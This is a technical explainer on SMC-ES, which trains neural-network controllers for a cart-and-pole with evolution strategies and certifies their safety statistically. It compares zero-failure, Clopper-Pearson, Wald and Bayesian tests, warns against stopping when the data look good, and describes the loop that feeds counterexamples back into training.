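Whether a pole falls can depend on a tiny change in one weight. If a policy scores 100 when a certain weight is above 1 and zero otherwise, the slope of the score is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a method that relies on the slope cannot improve the weight. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to the weight. At 0.9, about 16% of variants land above 1, for an average score of 16. At 0.95 the average is 31, so the average score has a slope where the original score is flat.

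An evolution strategy climbs this averaged score, $h_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\zeta[h(\theta+\sigma\zeta)]$. For fixed $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the expected value of the direction $g$ is $\sigma$ times the gradient of $h_\sigma$. The factor $\sigma$ changes only the length of $g$, and AdamW largely cancels this scaling.

Smoothing only works over a limited distance. From a weight of 0.6, only about one variant in 30,000 gets past 1, and if all the variants score zero, the direction is zero too. Salimans and colleagues had this problem in some Atari games, where randomly perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. A larger $\sigma$ extends the distance but blurs detail. The average can then favour a region where most variants do fairly well over a narrow peak where one policy does very well. That may suit a controller, though the solver returns the unperturbed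 policy and scores that policy on $\Sigma$.

### Why many weights make the estimate worse

Each pair of variants measures the slope along one random line through the space of weights. With two weights, a few random lines give a good idea of the steepest direction uphill, but with thousands, almost every random line is nearly at right angles to that direction.

For a score that changes linearly with the weights this is easy to calculate. If there are $d$ weights and $p$ pairs, the expected squared error of the estimated direction, relative to the squared length of the true one, is

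$$\frac{d+1}{p}$$

For the 19-weight network of Cao and colleagues, the error is as large as the signal with 20 pairs. Salimans and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons for simulated robots. With the cart's four inputs and one output, such a network has 4,545 weights and needs 4,546 pairs for the same accuracy. With 100 pairs, the estimate would be mostly noise. The search can still make progress because only the noise changes direction at every iteration, but it needs smaller steps and more of them.

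Having more weights does not always make the search harder. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on how many directions in weight space affect the score. They give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, because the search behaves exactly as before if the noise and learning rate are reduced. On Atari games, they got slightly better results with larger networks.

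Recent work on language models partly supports this. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports successful fine-tuning of models with billions of weights using a population of just 30. By the formula above, the estimated direction should have been almost pure noise. A plausible explanation is that a trained model is already close to many good solutions, so only a few directions matter. Training from scratch seems to be different. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that large populations are necessary for pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from text. A controller that starts from random weights is probably closer to the second case, so the result with a population of 30 is weak evidence that small populations would be enough for SMC-ES.

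### Practical devices

The formulas so far leave out several additions that Curcio and colleagues take from earlier work.

Ranking protects the search from extreme scores. Suppose one pair scores 96 and 90, and another scores 88 and −5,000 because its second variant crashed badly. The differences are 6 and 5,088, so without ranking the second perturbation would count 848 times as much as the first. Replacing the four scores with evenly spaced ranks from 0.5 down to −0.5 makes both differences 0.33. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspect that ranking is a decisive reason why evolution strategies are more robust than policy gradients, citing experiments with linear policies.

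Mania and colleagues object that ranks and adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, both change the direction of the step, which makes it hard to tell what the search is maximising. They instead divide the step by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes only its length. Without this division, steps on the Humanoid task would have been a thousand times larger at iteration 300 than at the start. SMC-ES uses both ranks and an adaptive optimiser, so in this respect it is closer to the search of Salimans and colleagues than to the basic random search it extends. Because of these two choices, the gradient formula for the smoothed score holds only approximately.

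An evolution strategy that uses only the ranks of the scores also normally behaves the same if all the rewards are doubled. *On invariance and linear convergence of evolution strategies* notes that an augmented Lagrangian destroys this property. In the worked example with $\mu = 1000$, tripling the rewards changes the scores of 78 and 90 to 278 and 270, which reverses their order. The units of the reward therefore affect how cautious the search is, at least until $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have adapted.

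Normalising the inputs puts all sensor readings on a common scale by subtracting each reading's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. Mania and colleagues describe a state in which one reading lies between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1. The same change to a weight would affect the action far more through the first reading than through the second. The group could not train a linear policy for Humanoid without normalisation. SMC-ES updates the averages during training from a small random share of the runs. The averages are part of the policy, so they have to stay fixed from the test onwards, like the weights.

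Early in training, most policies fail quickly but a few survive, so processors that finish short runs sit idle while others complete long ones. SMC-ES therefore starts with a short simulation horizon and lengthens it as the policy improves, up to the full $H$. Salimans and colleagues use a similar cap on run length. If the cap is twice the average run length, processors are busy more than half the time even in the worst case.

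The solver stops after a maximum number of iterations, or earlier if it has made no progress for a set number of steps. In Curr-ES, progress means a smaller worst violation until the search finds a safe policy, and a higher worst reward after that. When the solver is repairing a policy that failed its test, it stops as soon as the policy is safe on the enlarged $\Sigma$ and reaches the required reward. Raising the reward further would take time and isn't needed for the certificate.

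### Comparison with gradient-based reinforcement learning

An evolution strategy suits this problem mainly because it can maximise the lowest reward over a list of stored scenarios, minus a penalty for broken constraints. Policy-gradient methods maximise an average, and because they usually randomise the actions, replaying a scenario gives a different run each time.

Since the search needs no derivatives, the network itself can also use low-precision arithmetic or discontinuous functions. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping the derivative calculation saves about two thirds of the computation per run.

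The cost is in the amount of simulation, since each run yields only one score. Salimans and colleagues compared theirs with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a leading policy-gradient method at the time. They measured how many simulated steps each needed to reach the level TRPO had after five million:

| Task | Steps needed by the evolution strategy, relative to TRPO |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.30 |
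| HalfCheetah | 0.58 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.88 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 7.88 |

On the easier tasks, the evolution strategy often needed less data than the method it was compared with, but it needed seven or eight times as much on the harder hopping and walking tasks.

TRPO is now an old baseline. Newer methods such as soft actor-critic store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, whereas an evolution strategy uses each run for one update and discards it. Mania and colleagues compared their improved random search with published results for soft actor-critic. Random search scored slightly higher on Hopper after two million steps (3,306 against about 3,000) but far lower on HalfCheetah after ten million (5,024 against about 11,500). Curcio and colleagues accept that evolution strategies are less sample-efficient than deep reinforcement learning,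 and they compensate with large computing clusters.

Random search can also get stuck. Mania and colleagues trained policies from 100 random starting points per task and succeeded about 70% of the time, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of their simulated humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. In earlier trials, others stood still for a thousand steps to collect the benchmark's bonus for not falling, until the researchers removed the bonus from training. Curcio and colleagues also remove it, and instead require the robot to stay up as a safety constraint.

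### Other searches could take its place

None of these weaknesses affects the validity of the certificate. The test's error rate for a single verification call is the same whether the weights came from an evolution strategy, reinforcement learning or an engineer's guess. A sign error, a badly chosen $\lambda$ or a population that is too small can make the search slow or unsuccessful, but none of them makes the test easier for a bad policy to pass. Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of their test on published policies trained by other methods, and a few of those policies passed.

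A replacement for the evolution strategy must be able to train on a given list of scenarios, respect constraints and return a policy with a reward bound. The augmented Lagrangian also works with other search methods. *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) combines it with several of them and gets the smallest errors from particle swarms, in which many candidates move through the search space and influence one another, and from differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones.

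For very small networks, CMA-ES would be an obvious choice. It learns which weights should change together, and Heidrich-Meisner and Igel expect this to help with neural networks because the weights interact strongly. The number of values it has to learn grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network with 19 weights needs only 190 values, while one with 4,545 weights would need more than 10 million.

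## The verification step: how many runs without a failure are enough

The solver returns a policy that breaks no constraint in any scenario of $\Sigma$. This is weak evidence about other scenarios, because the search chose the weights for their results on $\Sigma$. SMC-ES therefore tests the policy on fresh scenarios from the scenario distribution. Each run independently produces a violation with the same unknown probability $p$. The tester has to decide from a finite number of runs whether $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

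### The zero-failure test

The simplest rule passes a policy only if $N$ runs in a row contain no violation. A policy with violation probability $p$ manages this with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, that is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the rule keeps its promise as long as $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is negative, we get

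$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$ the right-hand side is $-4.605/-0.01005 = 458.2$, so the tester needs 459 clean runs.

When $\varepsilon$ is small, $N$ is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. A tolerance ten times stricter therefore costs ten times as many runs, while extra confidence is cheap:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ = 5% | $\delta$ = 1% | $\delta$ = one in a million |
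|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |

The last row gives the tolerance needed to keep the chance of any violation in 100 runs at or below 1%. Aviation engineers use a figure of $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic failures per flight hour. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the test requires about 4.6 billion runs without a violation. These would take 53 days on 1,000 processors that each simulate one run per second, and a single violation, even on the last day, would make the test fail.

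The formula can also be solved for $p$. After $N$ runs without a failure, $p$ is at most $1-\delta^{1/N}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For 1,000 such runs and 99% confidence, this limit is 0.46%.

The zero-failure test is hard on good policies. Here is the chance of passing for several true violation probabilities:

| True violation probability | 459 clean runs | 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96% | 90% |
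| 0.1% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.004% |

A policy that fails once in a thousand runs has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% tolerance allows, but the shorter test still rejects it more than a third of the time. Such a rejection has some use in SMC-ES, which adds the failing scenario to the training set.

### Why SMC-ES uses more than 1,000 runs

Curcio and colleagues report that each SMC-ES certificate required "well over 1000 consecutive" successful runs, more than twice the 459 that the formula gives. Their test routine, `verify`, comes from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025), which used statistical model checking to design a controller for an industrial system with 1,276 equations.

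The SMC-ES paper states the theorem behind `verify` but gives no formula for the number of runs. According to the theorem, `verify` always stops and returns a finite list of counterexamples. If the list is empty, the policy is certified. Otherwise, `verify` keeps the violating scenarios up to a set maximum.

The Curr-ES paper (Curcio et al.) describes sequential sampling that estimates the violation probability, with stopping criteria that depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It also reports estimates for policies that failed, such as 13.66% for a soft actor-critic controller on the cart. A test that stopped at the first violation could not produce such an estimate, so the routine must keep sampling after a failure. It appears to serve as both an estimation procedure and a pass-or-fail test.

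Estimating $p$ to within $\pm\varepsilon$ takes more runs than checking that it is small. The standard formula comes from a bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959, also known as the Hoeffding bound:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$ this gives 26,492 runs, about 58 times as many as the zero-failure test. The bound must hold for every possible $p$, including values near one half, where the observed share of violations varies most. At $p=1\%$ the variance is about 25 times smaller, but the bound still requires the same number of runs.

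The Curr-ES paper cites Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2019), *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, for its sampling method. The method first appeared in a 2017 conference paper. It replaces Okamoto's bound with a sharper one by Pascal Massart, which depends on $p$. At $p=5\%$, Massart's bound requires about a fifth as many runs as Okamoto's. Since $p$ is unknown, the scheme first computes an interval that probably contains it, then applies Massart's bound to the value in that interval that requires the most runs. It stops once the number of runs is large enough for that value.

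If `verify` works this way and divides $\delta$ equally between the interval and the bound, it should stop after about 1,060 runs without a violation. The published form of Massart's bound holds only when $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. If `verify` takes that condition into account, the number rises to about 1,580. Both figures fit "well over 1000", but they are reconstructed, and the routine may use a different rule.

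The certificate holds whichever stopping rule `verify` uses, as long as the rule looks only at the results so far. Such a rule always stops a violation-free sequence after the same number of runs, $N$, so `verify` passes a policy only if its first $N$ runs are all violation-free. This is a zero-failure test with a larger $N$, and the derivation above applies unchanged. With $N=1{,}000$, a policy over the 1% limit has at most a 0.0043% chance of passing, whereas the stated $\delta$ allows 1%.

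For a single verification call, the SMC-ES certificates support a stronger guarantee than the one stated, limiting the violation probability to 0.46% at 99% confidence rather than 1%. However, the stricter test also rejects more good policies. A policy needs a violation probability of no more than about 0.01% to have a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 runs.

### Tests that can forgive a failure

A tester who doesn't want to reject a good policy over one unlucky run can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper limit after $v$ violations in $N$ runs is the value of $p$ at which $v$ or fewer violations would have probability $\delta$. With $v=0$, this is the zero-failure formula. Establishing the 1% limit at 99% confidence takes 662 runs with one violation, 838 with two, and 1,001 with three.

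A tester who decides in advance to do 662 runs and allow one violation gets the same certificate as from 459 clean runs. The plan passes a policy with $p=0.1\%$ in 86% of cases instead of 63%. Finding these numbers requires a short search by computer, but Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a formula that avoids it. For up to $m$ violations,

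$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \sqrt{2m\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

is always enough, though it asks for 865 runs where 662 would do. They recommend allowing some violations when no design can satisfy the requirement in every case, as with the noisy cart.

The two-sided version of the interval also gives a lower limit for $p$, which a safety certificate doesn't need. Half of $\delta$ goes to that limit, so the number of clean runs required rises to 528. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the two-sided interval always lies inside the one from the Hoeffding bound, so there is no statistical reason to prefer the Hoeffding bound.

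Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, can answer whether a probability exceeds a threshold, which was the original question of statistical model checking according to Jegourel and colleagues. The tester names two violation probabilities, one clearly acceptable and one unacceptable, say 0.1% and 1%. After every run, the test computes the likelihood of the results so far under 0.1%, divided by their likelihood under 1%. A run without a violation multiplies this ratio by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009, and a violation divides it by 10. The policy passes if the ratio reaches 100 and fails if it falls to 1/100.

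With these settings, a policy passes after 509 runs without a violation. Each violation adds about 255 runs to this requirement, and three violations within the first 257 runs make the policy fail. A policy with $p=0.1\%$ has at most a 1% chance of rejection, compared with 37% in the zero-failure test, and needs a little under 700 runs on average. Policies between 0.1% and 1% may pass or fail. This indifference region is unavoidable, and the test takes longer the closer the two values are.

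In SNES, Belzner and Wirsing use a Bayesian test that starts from a uniform belief, with every probability equally plausible. After $s$ satisfactions and $v$ violations, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$. The confidence is the share of this distribution above the required probability. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ is

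$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$$

so it reaches 99% after 458 runs, one fewer than in the zero-failure test. The uniform belief counts like one clean run that nobody simulated.

After every run, SNES accepts the policy if confidence that it meets the requirement has reached the required level, and rejects it if confidence that it fails the requirement has reached that level. When the required probability and confidence are both 99%, the starting belief is so cautious that SNES rejects the policy if a single violation occurs in the first 14 runs. A tester with good reason to expect a safe policy could start from a more favourable belief, but would have to justify it.

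All of these tests can deliver the same 1% limit at 99% confidence:

| Test | Runs needed without a violation | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test | 459 | fails |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 459 | 662, if planned in advance |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 528 | 740, if planned in advance |
| Bayesian, uniform belief | 458 | 661, unless it comes in the first 14 |
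| Wald, 0.1% against 1% | 509 | 765 |
| Okamoto, error of 1% | 26,492 | narrowly misses, at 1.004% |

### Stopping when the data look good

The condition "if planned in advance" is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester plans 459 runs and sees a violation in run 300. The table says that 662 runs with one violation are just as good, so the tester carries on. If another violation follows, 838 runs with two would still do. Each of these plans has an error rate of at most 1% by itself, but a bad policy now gets several chances to pass. For a policy just over the 1% limit, the chances add up as follows:

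| Tester stops and passes the policy at | Chance that it has passed by then |
|---|---|
| 459 runs, no violation | 1.0% |
| 662 runs, at most one | 1.6% |
| 838 runs, at most two | 2.0% |
| 1,001 runs, at most three | 2.4% |

The error rate keeps growing if the tester continues. A policy exactly at the limit would be certain to pass eventually, because the tester stops as soon as random fluctuations make the record look good enough.

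Checking the results after every run does not by itself invalidate either test. The zero-failure test passes only if every run is free of violations, so a tester can stop at the first violation. Wald's test is designed for checking after every run. When the true violation probability is 1%, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% over 1% has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs.

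Published methods have made this mistake. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested neural controllers with Clopper-Pearson bounds to avoid Wald's indifference region. Their algorithm simulates runs in batches. After each batch, it computes the error probability as if the total number of runs had been fixed in advance, and it stops once that probability is low enough. They state that the algorithm gives a wrong answer no more often than the chosen rate. But with batches of one run and a 1% limit, it would stop at the same points as the tester above and wrongly pass a policy just over the limit at least 1.5% of the time.

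Their experiments are still informative, because the problem is serious only when the true probability is close to the threshold. One controller, for a two-legged robot, had layers of 400 neurons, too large for the exhaustive tools of the time. The statistical test needed at most about 160 runs on average for any of the robot's requirements, and about half a second, though the thresholds were much looser than 1%. The group repeated each test 100 times. In one case with a target error rate of 1%, two of the 100 repetitions disagreed with the majority, and the group attributes the excess to the small number of repetitions. That may well be right, but the theory does not rule out a true error rate above 1%.

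Budde and colleagues (2025) reviewed the statistical methods behind existing model checkers. They classify it as unsound to recompute a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, because the interval's width is correlated with the estimate. If the first runs happen to include few or no failures, the estimate is close to zero and the interval is narrow, so the procedure tends to stop when the estimate is wrong. Jegourel and colleagues give the same warning and name UPPAAL-SMC as a tool that stops this way.

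Budde and colleagues also found tools that are sound but use more runs than necessary, mostly because of Okamoto's bound. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, with the number of runs computed in advance for the worst case, $p=\tfrac12$. For an error of $\pm1\%$ at 99% confidence, this takes roughly 16,700 runs instead of the 26,492 required by Okamoto's bound.

Checking the results early can save runs, provided that the method accounts for it. One way is to use a stricter $\delta$ at every check to keep the combined error within the limit, but Budde and colleagues note that the right value is very hard to compute even for a few hundred runs. Another is to spend part of $\delta$ on a rough first estimate and use it to choose the size of the main sample. They place the scheme of Jegourel and colleagues in this second group and consider it sound. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation*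 (2008) allows checks only at a few planned sample sizes. The smallest comes from the zero-failure formula and the largest from Okamoto's, each with a stricter $\delta$.

The Bayesian test also stops when the data look good. This does not change what its confidence means, because the updated belief depends only on the results, not on the tester's plans. If policies were drawn from the uniform starting belief, at most 1% of those that pass would be over the limit. But a particular policy with a failure probability just over 1% has about a 1.6% chance of passing by run 661, so SNES does not bound the error rate as the SMC-ES certificate does. Belzner and Wirsing describe their confidence requirement as a bound on the rate of false results, but this bound holds only on average over the starting belief.

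### What the sampling has to get right

All these calculations assume independent runs. Disturbances within a run may depend on each other, as gusts of wind do, but one scenario must not influence the next. The scenarios also have to be new. A policy will probably pass scenarios it trained on, so testing it on $\Sigma$ again would not show how often it fails on others.

A test can reuse scenarios by accident because computers do not produce real randomness. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that statistical model checkers rely on a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. They fix one of their seeds so that others can repeat their experiments. In a loop like SMC-ES, fixing the test's seed would be a serious mistake,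 because every test would draw the same scenarios, including the counterexamples that the solver has just trained on.

When simulations run in parallel, 1,000 processors that start from the same random seed simulate one scenario 1,000 times, so a policy that fails in half of all scenarios has a 50% chance of passing. Discarding runs that crash or take too long can also bias the result, since a simulator is most likely to crash when the robot is moving violently.

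For very strict tolerances, the size of the seed also matters. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, too few for the 4.6 billion different runs that $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$ requires if every scenario gets its own seed.

The policy must stay fixed, and so must the software that runs it on a physical machine. SMC-ES trains its networks in PyTorch and can export them to another format, which other tools use to generate C code for small processors. The exported network may round numbers slightly differently, so it is safest to test the exported version.

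### Failures too rare to sample

Plain sampling is a poor way to measure very rare failures. Estimating a violation probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value, at 99% confidence, requires about 1.1 billion runs under a Hoeffding-type bound that Jegourel and colleagues prove, and nearly all of those runs would contain no violation. Physicists simulating neutrons passing through thick shields faced the same problem around 1950 and developed two methods that are now standard for rare events.

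Importance sampling makes failures more common and corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose the pole falls only if one particular gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million runs. The tester can instead draw the gust from a distribution centred on 4.75, so that half of the runs end in a fall. Each fall is then weighted by the probability of that gust under the true distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. In this example, a few thousand runs are enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 10%.

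Importance sampling works so well here because we know which gust matters and in which direction to push it. A noisy run of the cart contains 5,000 random errors, and nobody knows which combination of them would make a neural-network controller fail. Changing all of them a little doesn't solve the problem, because the weight of a run is the product of 5,000 factors. If the tester shifts every error by a tenth of a standard deviation, weights commonly differ by a factor of 1,000 or more, and a handful of runs determine the estimate. The altered distribution may also make one kind of failure common and miss another, in which case the estimate is too low even though the results look consistent.

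Importance splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the distribution. For the cart, the stages could be increasing angles of the pole up to the limit of 0.8 radians. The tester simulates many runs, saves the state of each one that reaches the first angle, and continues several copies from there with new disturbances. The tester repeats this at each further angle, then multiplies the fractions of runs that reached each stage to estimate the probability of a fall. If one run in ten completes each of six stages, 1,000 partial runs per stage are enough to see failures that happen once in a million runs, though the estimate is rough.

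Splitting depends on a good measure of how close a run is to failure. The angle of the pole is a natural choice, but a neural network can also fail without warning, for example by giving one violent push in a small region of states where training went wrong. The angle may still look safe one step before a run enters such a region, so the stages do not lead the search towards it. The method also needs randomness during the run. In the SMC-ES benchmarks without added noise, only the initial state is random, so all copies of a saved run would continue identically.

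Both methods also rule out the zero-failure formula and the Clopper-Pearson interval, because a weighted fall is not a plain yes-or-no result and copies of the same run are not independent. The usual error bars for these methods rely on large-sample approximations, a kind of shortcut that Budde and colleagues call unsound. For a neural controller, rare-event simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for certifying that they are rare. A fall that it finds is a real counterexample, whatever its weight, because the simulator can replay the scenario.

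## How verification results feed back into the search

Testing a policy gives the search the scenarios in which the policy failed and an estimate of how likely it is to meet its requirement. SMC-ES adds the failing scenarios to its training set. SNES, the older system, uses the estimate to decide how much weight to give safety relative to reward.

### The loop in SMC-ES

The main algorithm of SMC-ES has five steps:

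1. Choose a starting set of training scenarios, $\Sigma$.
2. Run the solver on $\Sigma$. If it finds no safe policy, stop without a result.
3. Test the solver's policy on fresh scenarios.
4. If the test finds no violation, return the policy with its certificate.
5. Otherwise, add the counterexamples to $\Sigma$ and go back to step 2, unless the computing budget has run out.

In theory any finite starting set would do, since the test can find what the set leaves out, but a poor one is likely to cost extra rounds. Curcio and colleagues therefore sample many initial states and use K-Medoids, a clustering method, to keep the most representative ones. K-Medoids looks for the states that minimise the total distance from each sampled state to the nearest one kept. Suppose it has to keep three of these nine cart positions, in centimetres from the centre of the track:

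−30, −28, −26, −1, 0, 2, 24, 27, 29

It keeps −28, 0 and 27. In Curr-ES, each state that it keeps then gets a randomly drawn sequence of disturbances.

K-Medoids gives better coverage than three random draws, which could all have come from the same side of the track. But it tends to pick typical states, and here it leaves out the two extremes, −30 and 29. A pole is hardest to keep from falling near the end of the track, so the first test may well find failures there.

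### Repairs after a failed test

For repairs, SMC-ES switches from the average to the worst result over the selected scenarios and lowers the learning rate. It keeps the penalty settings $\lambda$ and $\mu$, so it does not have to retune the penalty for violations from scratch.

Using the worst result instead of the average matters mainly for the reward. Suppose the current policy earns 421 and 435 points in two selected scenarios, and a variant earns 415 and 460. The average rises from 428 to 437.5, so a search using averages would move towards the variant. But the lowest reward, on which the promised reward depends, falls from 421 to 415. For violations, both methods at least identify the same variants as safe, because the average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero.

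A lower learning rate makes sense because a policy that failed in only a few of 1,000 runs is already good, and large steps could undo what it has learned. Small steps also help because the lowest reward may come from a different scenario at each iteration, which makes the search direction erratic. This reasoning holds only if a repair starts from the failed policy's weights. The pseudocode does not specify this, but Curcio and colleagues describe the later solver calls as refinements. They also lower the learning rate for repairs in Curr-ES.

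The margin $\tau$ lowers the test's reward threshold from $\gamma$, the lowest reward on $\Sigma$, to $\hat\gamma=(1-\tau)\gamma$. Without this margin, almost every policy would fail. Suppose $\Sigma$ contains 20 random scenarios and the policy does no better on them than on any others. A new scenario then has a 1 in 21 chance of giving the lowest reward of all 21. That is nearly 5%, far above the 1% tolerance.

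After a failed test, $\hat\gamma$ stays the same and serves as the target for both the repair and the next test. If each round instead lowered it by another 5%, the promised reward would fall by 40% in ten rounds.

With a fixed bound, the margin protects only the first test. A repair stops once it reaches $\hat\gamma$, so the policy may earn barely more than that in its worst training scenario and fail again on a fresh scenario that is only slightly harder. Training the repaired policy a little past $\hat\gamma$ would restore the margin but take more iterations. The formula also assumes positive rewards. With $\gamma=-100$ and $\tau=5\%$ it gives −95, which is stricter than the original bound.

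### One cycle on the cart and pole

This example uses the limits of the Curr-ES cart, and the other numbers are invented. A run lasts 500 steps and earns at most one point per step. The margin is 5%, and $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$.

SMC-ES samples 2,000 initial states and keeps 20 of them. The solver trains a policy until it stays within all limits in these 20 scenarios. The policy's lowest reward across them is 450, so the passing threshold in the test will be $0.95\times450=427.5$ points.

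The policy does well in most of the fresh scenarios. In one, the cart starts 0.25 metres right of centre with the pole leaning to the right. The only way to keep the pole from falling is to move the cart further right until it is underneath, and the policy moves the cart past the limit of 0.35 metres. The cart spends three steps at 0.36, 0.37 and 0.36 metres before it turns back, so the accumulated violation is 0.04. The run still earns 435 points. In another, the pole sways for a long time before it settles, and the run breaks no limit but earns only 421 points. Both are counterexamples, and $\Sigma$ grows to 22.

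The solver now runs the policy on all 22 scenarios. Only the two new ones are Pareto-worst, because one has the largest violation and the other the lowest reward. The solver therefore tries every variant on these two. After some iterations, the policy pushes harder at the start. The cart gets under the pole sooner and turns back at 0.34 metres, and the run in which the pole swayed earns 428 points. The policy is safe in all 22 scenarios and earns at least 427.5 in each, so the solver stops.

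The second test starts again from zero with new scenarios, because the clean runs from the first test belong to a policy with different weights. One run fails, near the left end of the track with the pole leaning left, which is the mirror image of the earlier failure. The cart behaves the same way in both directions, but a neural network may not, and training on the right-hand case did not fix the left-hand one.

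After another repair, the policy completes more than 1,000 fresh runs without a violation. SMC-ES returns it with a certificate for 427.5 points and a violation probability of at most 1%. (Three tests also give bad policies three chances to pass by luck, which affects the overall confidence.)

### Where the loop comes from

The same pattern is well known in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In 2006 Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues used it in Sketch, a system that fills in the missing parts of an unfinished program. Sketch proposes a completion that works on a few inputs, searches for an input on which it fails, and adds that input to those the next completion must handle. This search covers every input up to a fixed size, so a program that passes is correct for all of them.

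An even earlier paper, *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies* (2002), proposed evolving small finite-state controllers and using a model checker to check each one for safety before trying it on the real system. Model checkers usually report how a failure came about, but this method discarded unsafe controllers without feeding that information back into the search.

SMC-ES is based directly on the design method of Esposito and colleagues, which already combined simulation, black-box search and statistical model checking. They applied it to an industrial plant described by 1,276 equations, with 152 continuous and 38 discrete state variables. The method found designs with tight guarantees within a few hours on an ordinary workstation, and mapped the tradeoff between two conflicting performance measures.

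Curcio and colleagues describe this earlier method as suited to low-dimensional problems, in which a designer sets a few parameters so that the system meets its requirements. A plant with many equations makes each simulation slower, but the difficulty of the search depends more on the number of parameters. SMC-ES keeps the loop and the test but replaces the search with an evolution strategy that can handle neural networks with thousands of weights. The new search tries to maximise the guaranteed reward as well as meet the safety requirements.

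### Why the training scenarios cannot certify a policy

By the later rounds, $\Sigma$ may contain several hundred scenarios, and the solver's policy is safe in all of them. These scenarios can't be counted as clean runs to replace the test, because the formula that requires 459 clean runs assumes that the policy was fixed before the scenarios were drawn.

Suppose a search tries 10,000 policies on a set $\Sigma$ of 459 random training scenarios, and every policy has a violation probability of exactly 1%. Each policy has about a 1% chance of passing all 459 scenarios, so about 99 policies will pass. The solver looks for such policies and returns one of them, so we should expect a perfect record on $\Sigma$ even though no policy is better than the rest.

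$\Sigma$ is not a random sample either. K-Medoids selected some of its scenarios as typical, and the rest are included because an earlier policy failed in them.

### Why the loop may never succeed

Each round of SMC-ES always ends, because the test always stops and the solver has an iteration limit, but there is no limit on how many rounds a policy may need. Sketch can find only finitely many counterexamples because it has finitely many inputs to check, whereas the cart has infinitely many scenarios, and a repair for one may cause a failure in another. Curcio and colleagues acknowledge that the test could in theory keep finding counterexamples forever, which they attribute to the undecidability of the underlying problem, so the algorithm needs a computing budget.

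SMC-ES can also stop too early. Suppose that in one scenario in a thousand, the cart starts so close to the end of the track, with the pole falling outwards, that no policy could save it. The certificate would allow these failures, because 0.1% is well below the 1% limit. But a test with 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such scenario. If that scenario enters $\Sigma$, no policy can be safe on all of $\Sigma$, so the algorithm stops at step 2 without a result, even though an acceptable policy may exist.

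SMC-ES would need both to discard the impossible scenario and to use a test that allows a few violations, because the next test would probably draw another impossible scenario. Curr-ES makes this problem less likely at the outset by starting from its mathematically certified region.

A safe policy may therefore exist even if a run ends without finding one. The solver may have missed it, the budget may have been too small, or a single impossible scenario may have blocked the search.

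### How counterexamples change the training mix

Counterexamples are all scenarios where a policy failed, so $\Sigma$ soon contains a much larger share of hard scenarios than the scenario distribution does. A method that trains on the average over $\Sigma$ would then perform worse in ordinary runs in order to improve in rare ones. SMC-ES is less sensitive to this during repairs, because the lowest reward and the largest violation do not depend on how often a scenario appears in $\Sigma$. Curr-ES averages over the Pareto-worst scenarios, so similar counterexamples can each count toward the result.

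But one very hard scenario can dominate the search in either system. Suppose no policy can earn more than 300 points from the edge of the track. Once the policy is safe and earns 300 there, raising its reward in ordinary runs from 350 to 450 doesn't raise the lowest reward, so the solver doesn't favor policies that do this. If the promised reward was 427.5, the repair can't reach it. The solver then runs until it hits its limit and returns a policy with a lower reward, and the promised reward presumably has to be lowered too.

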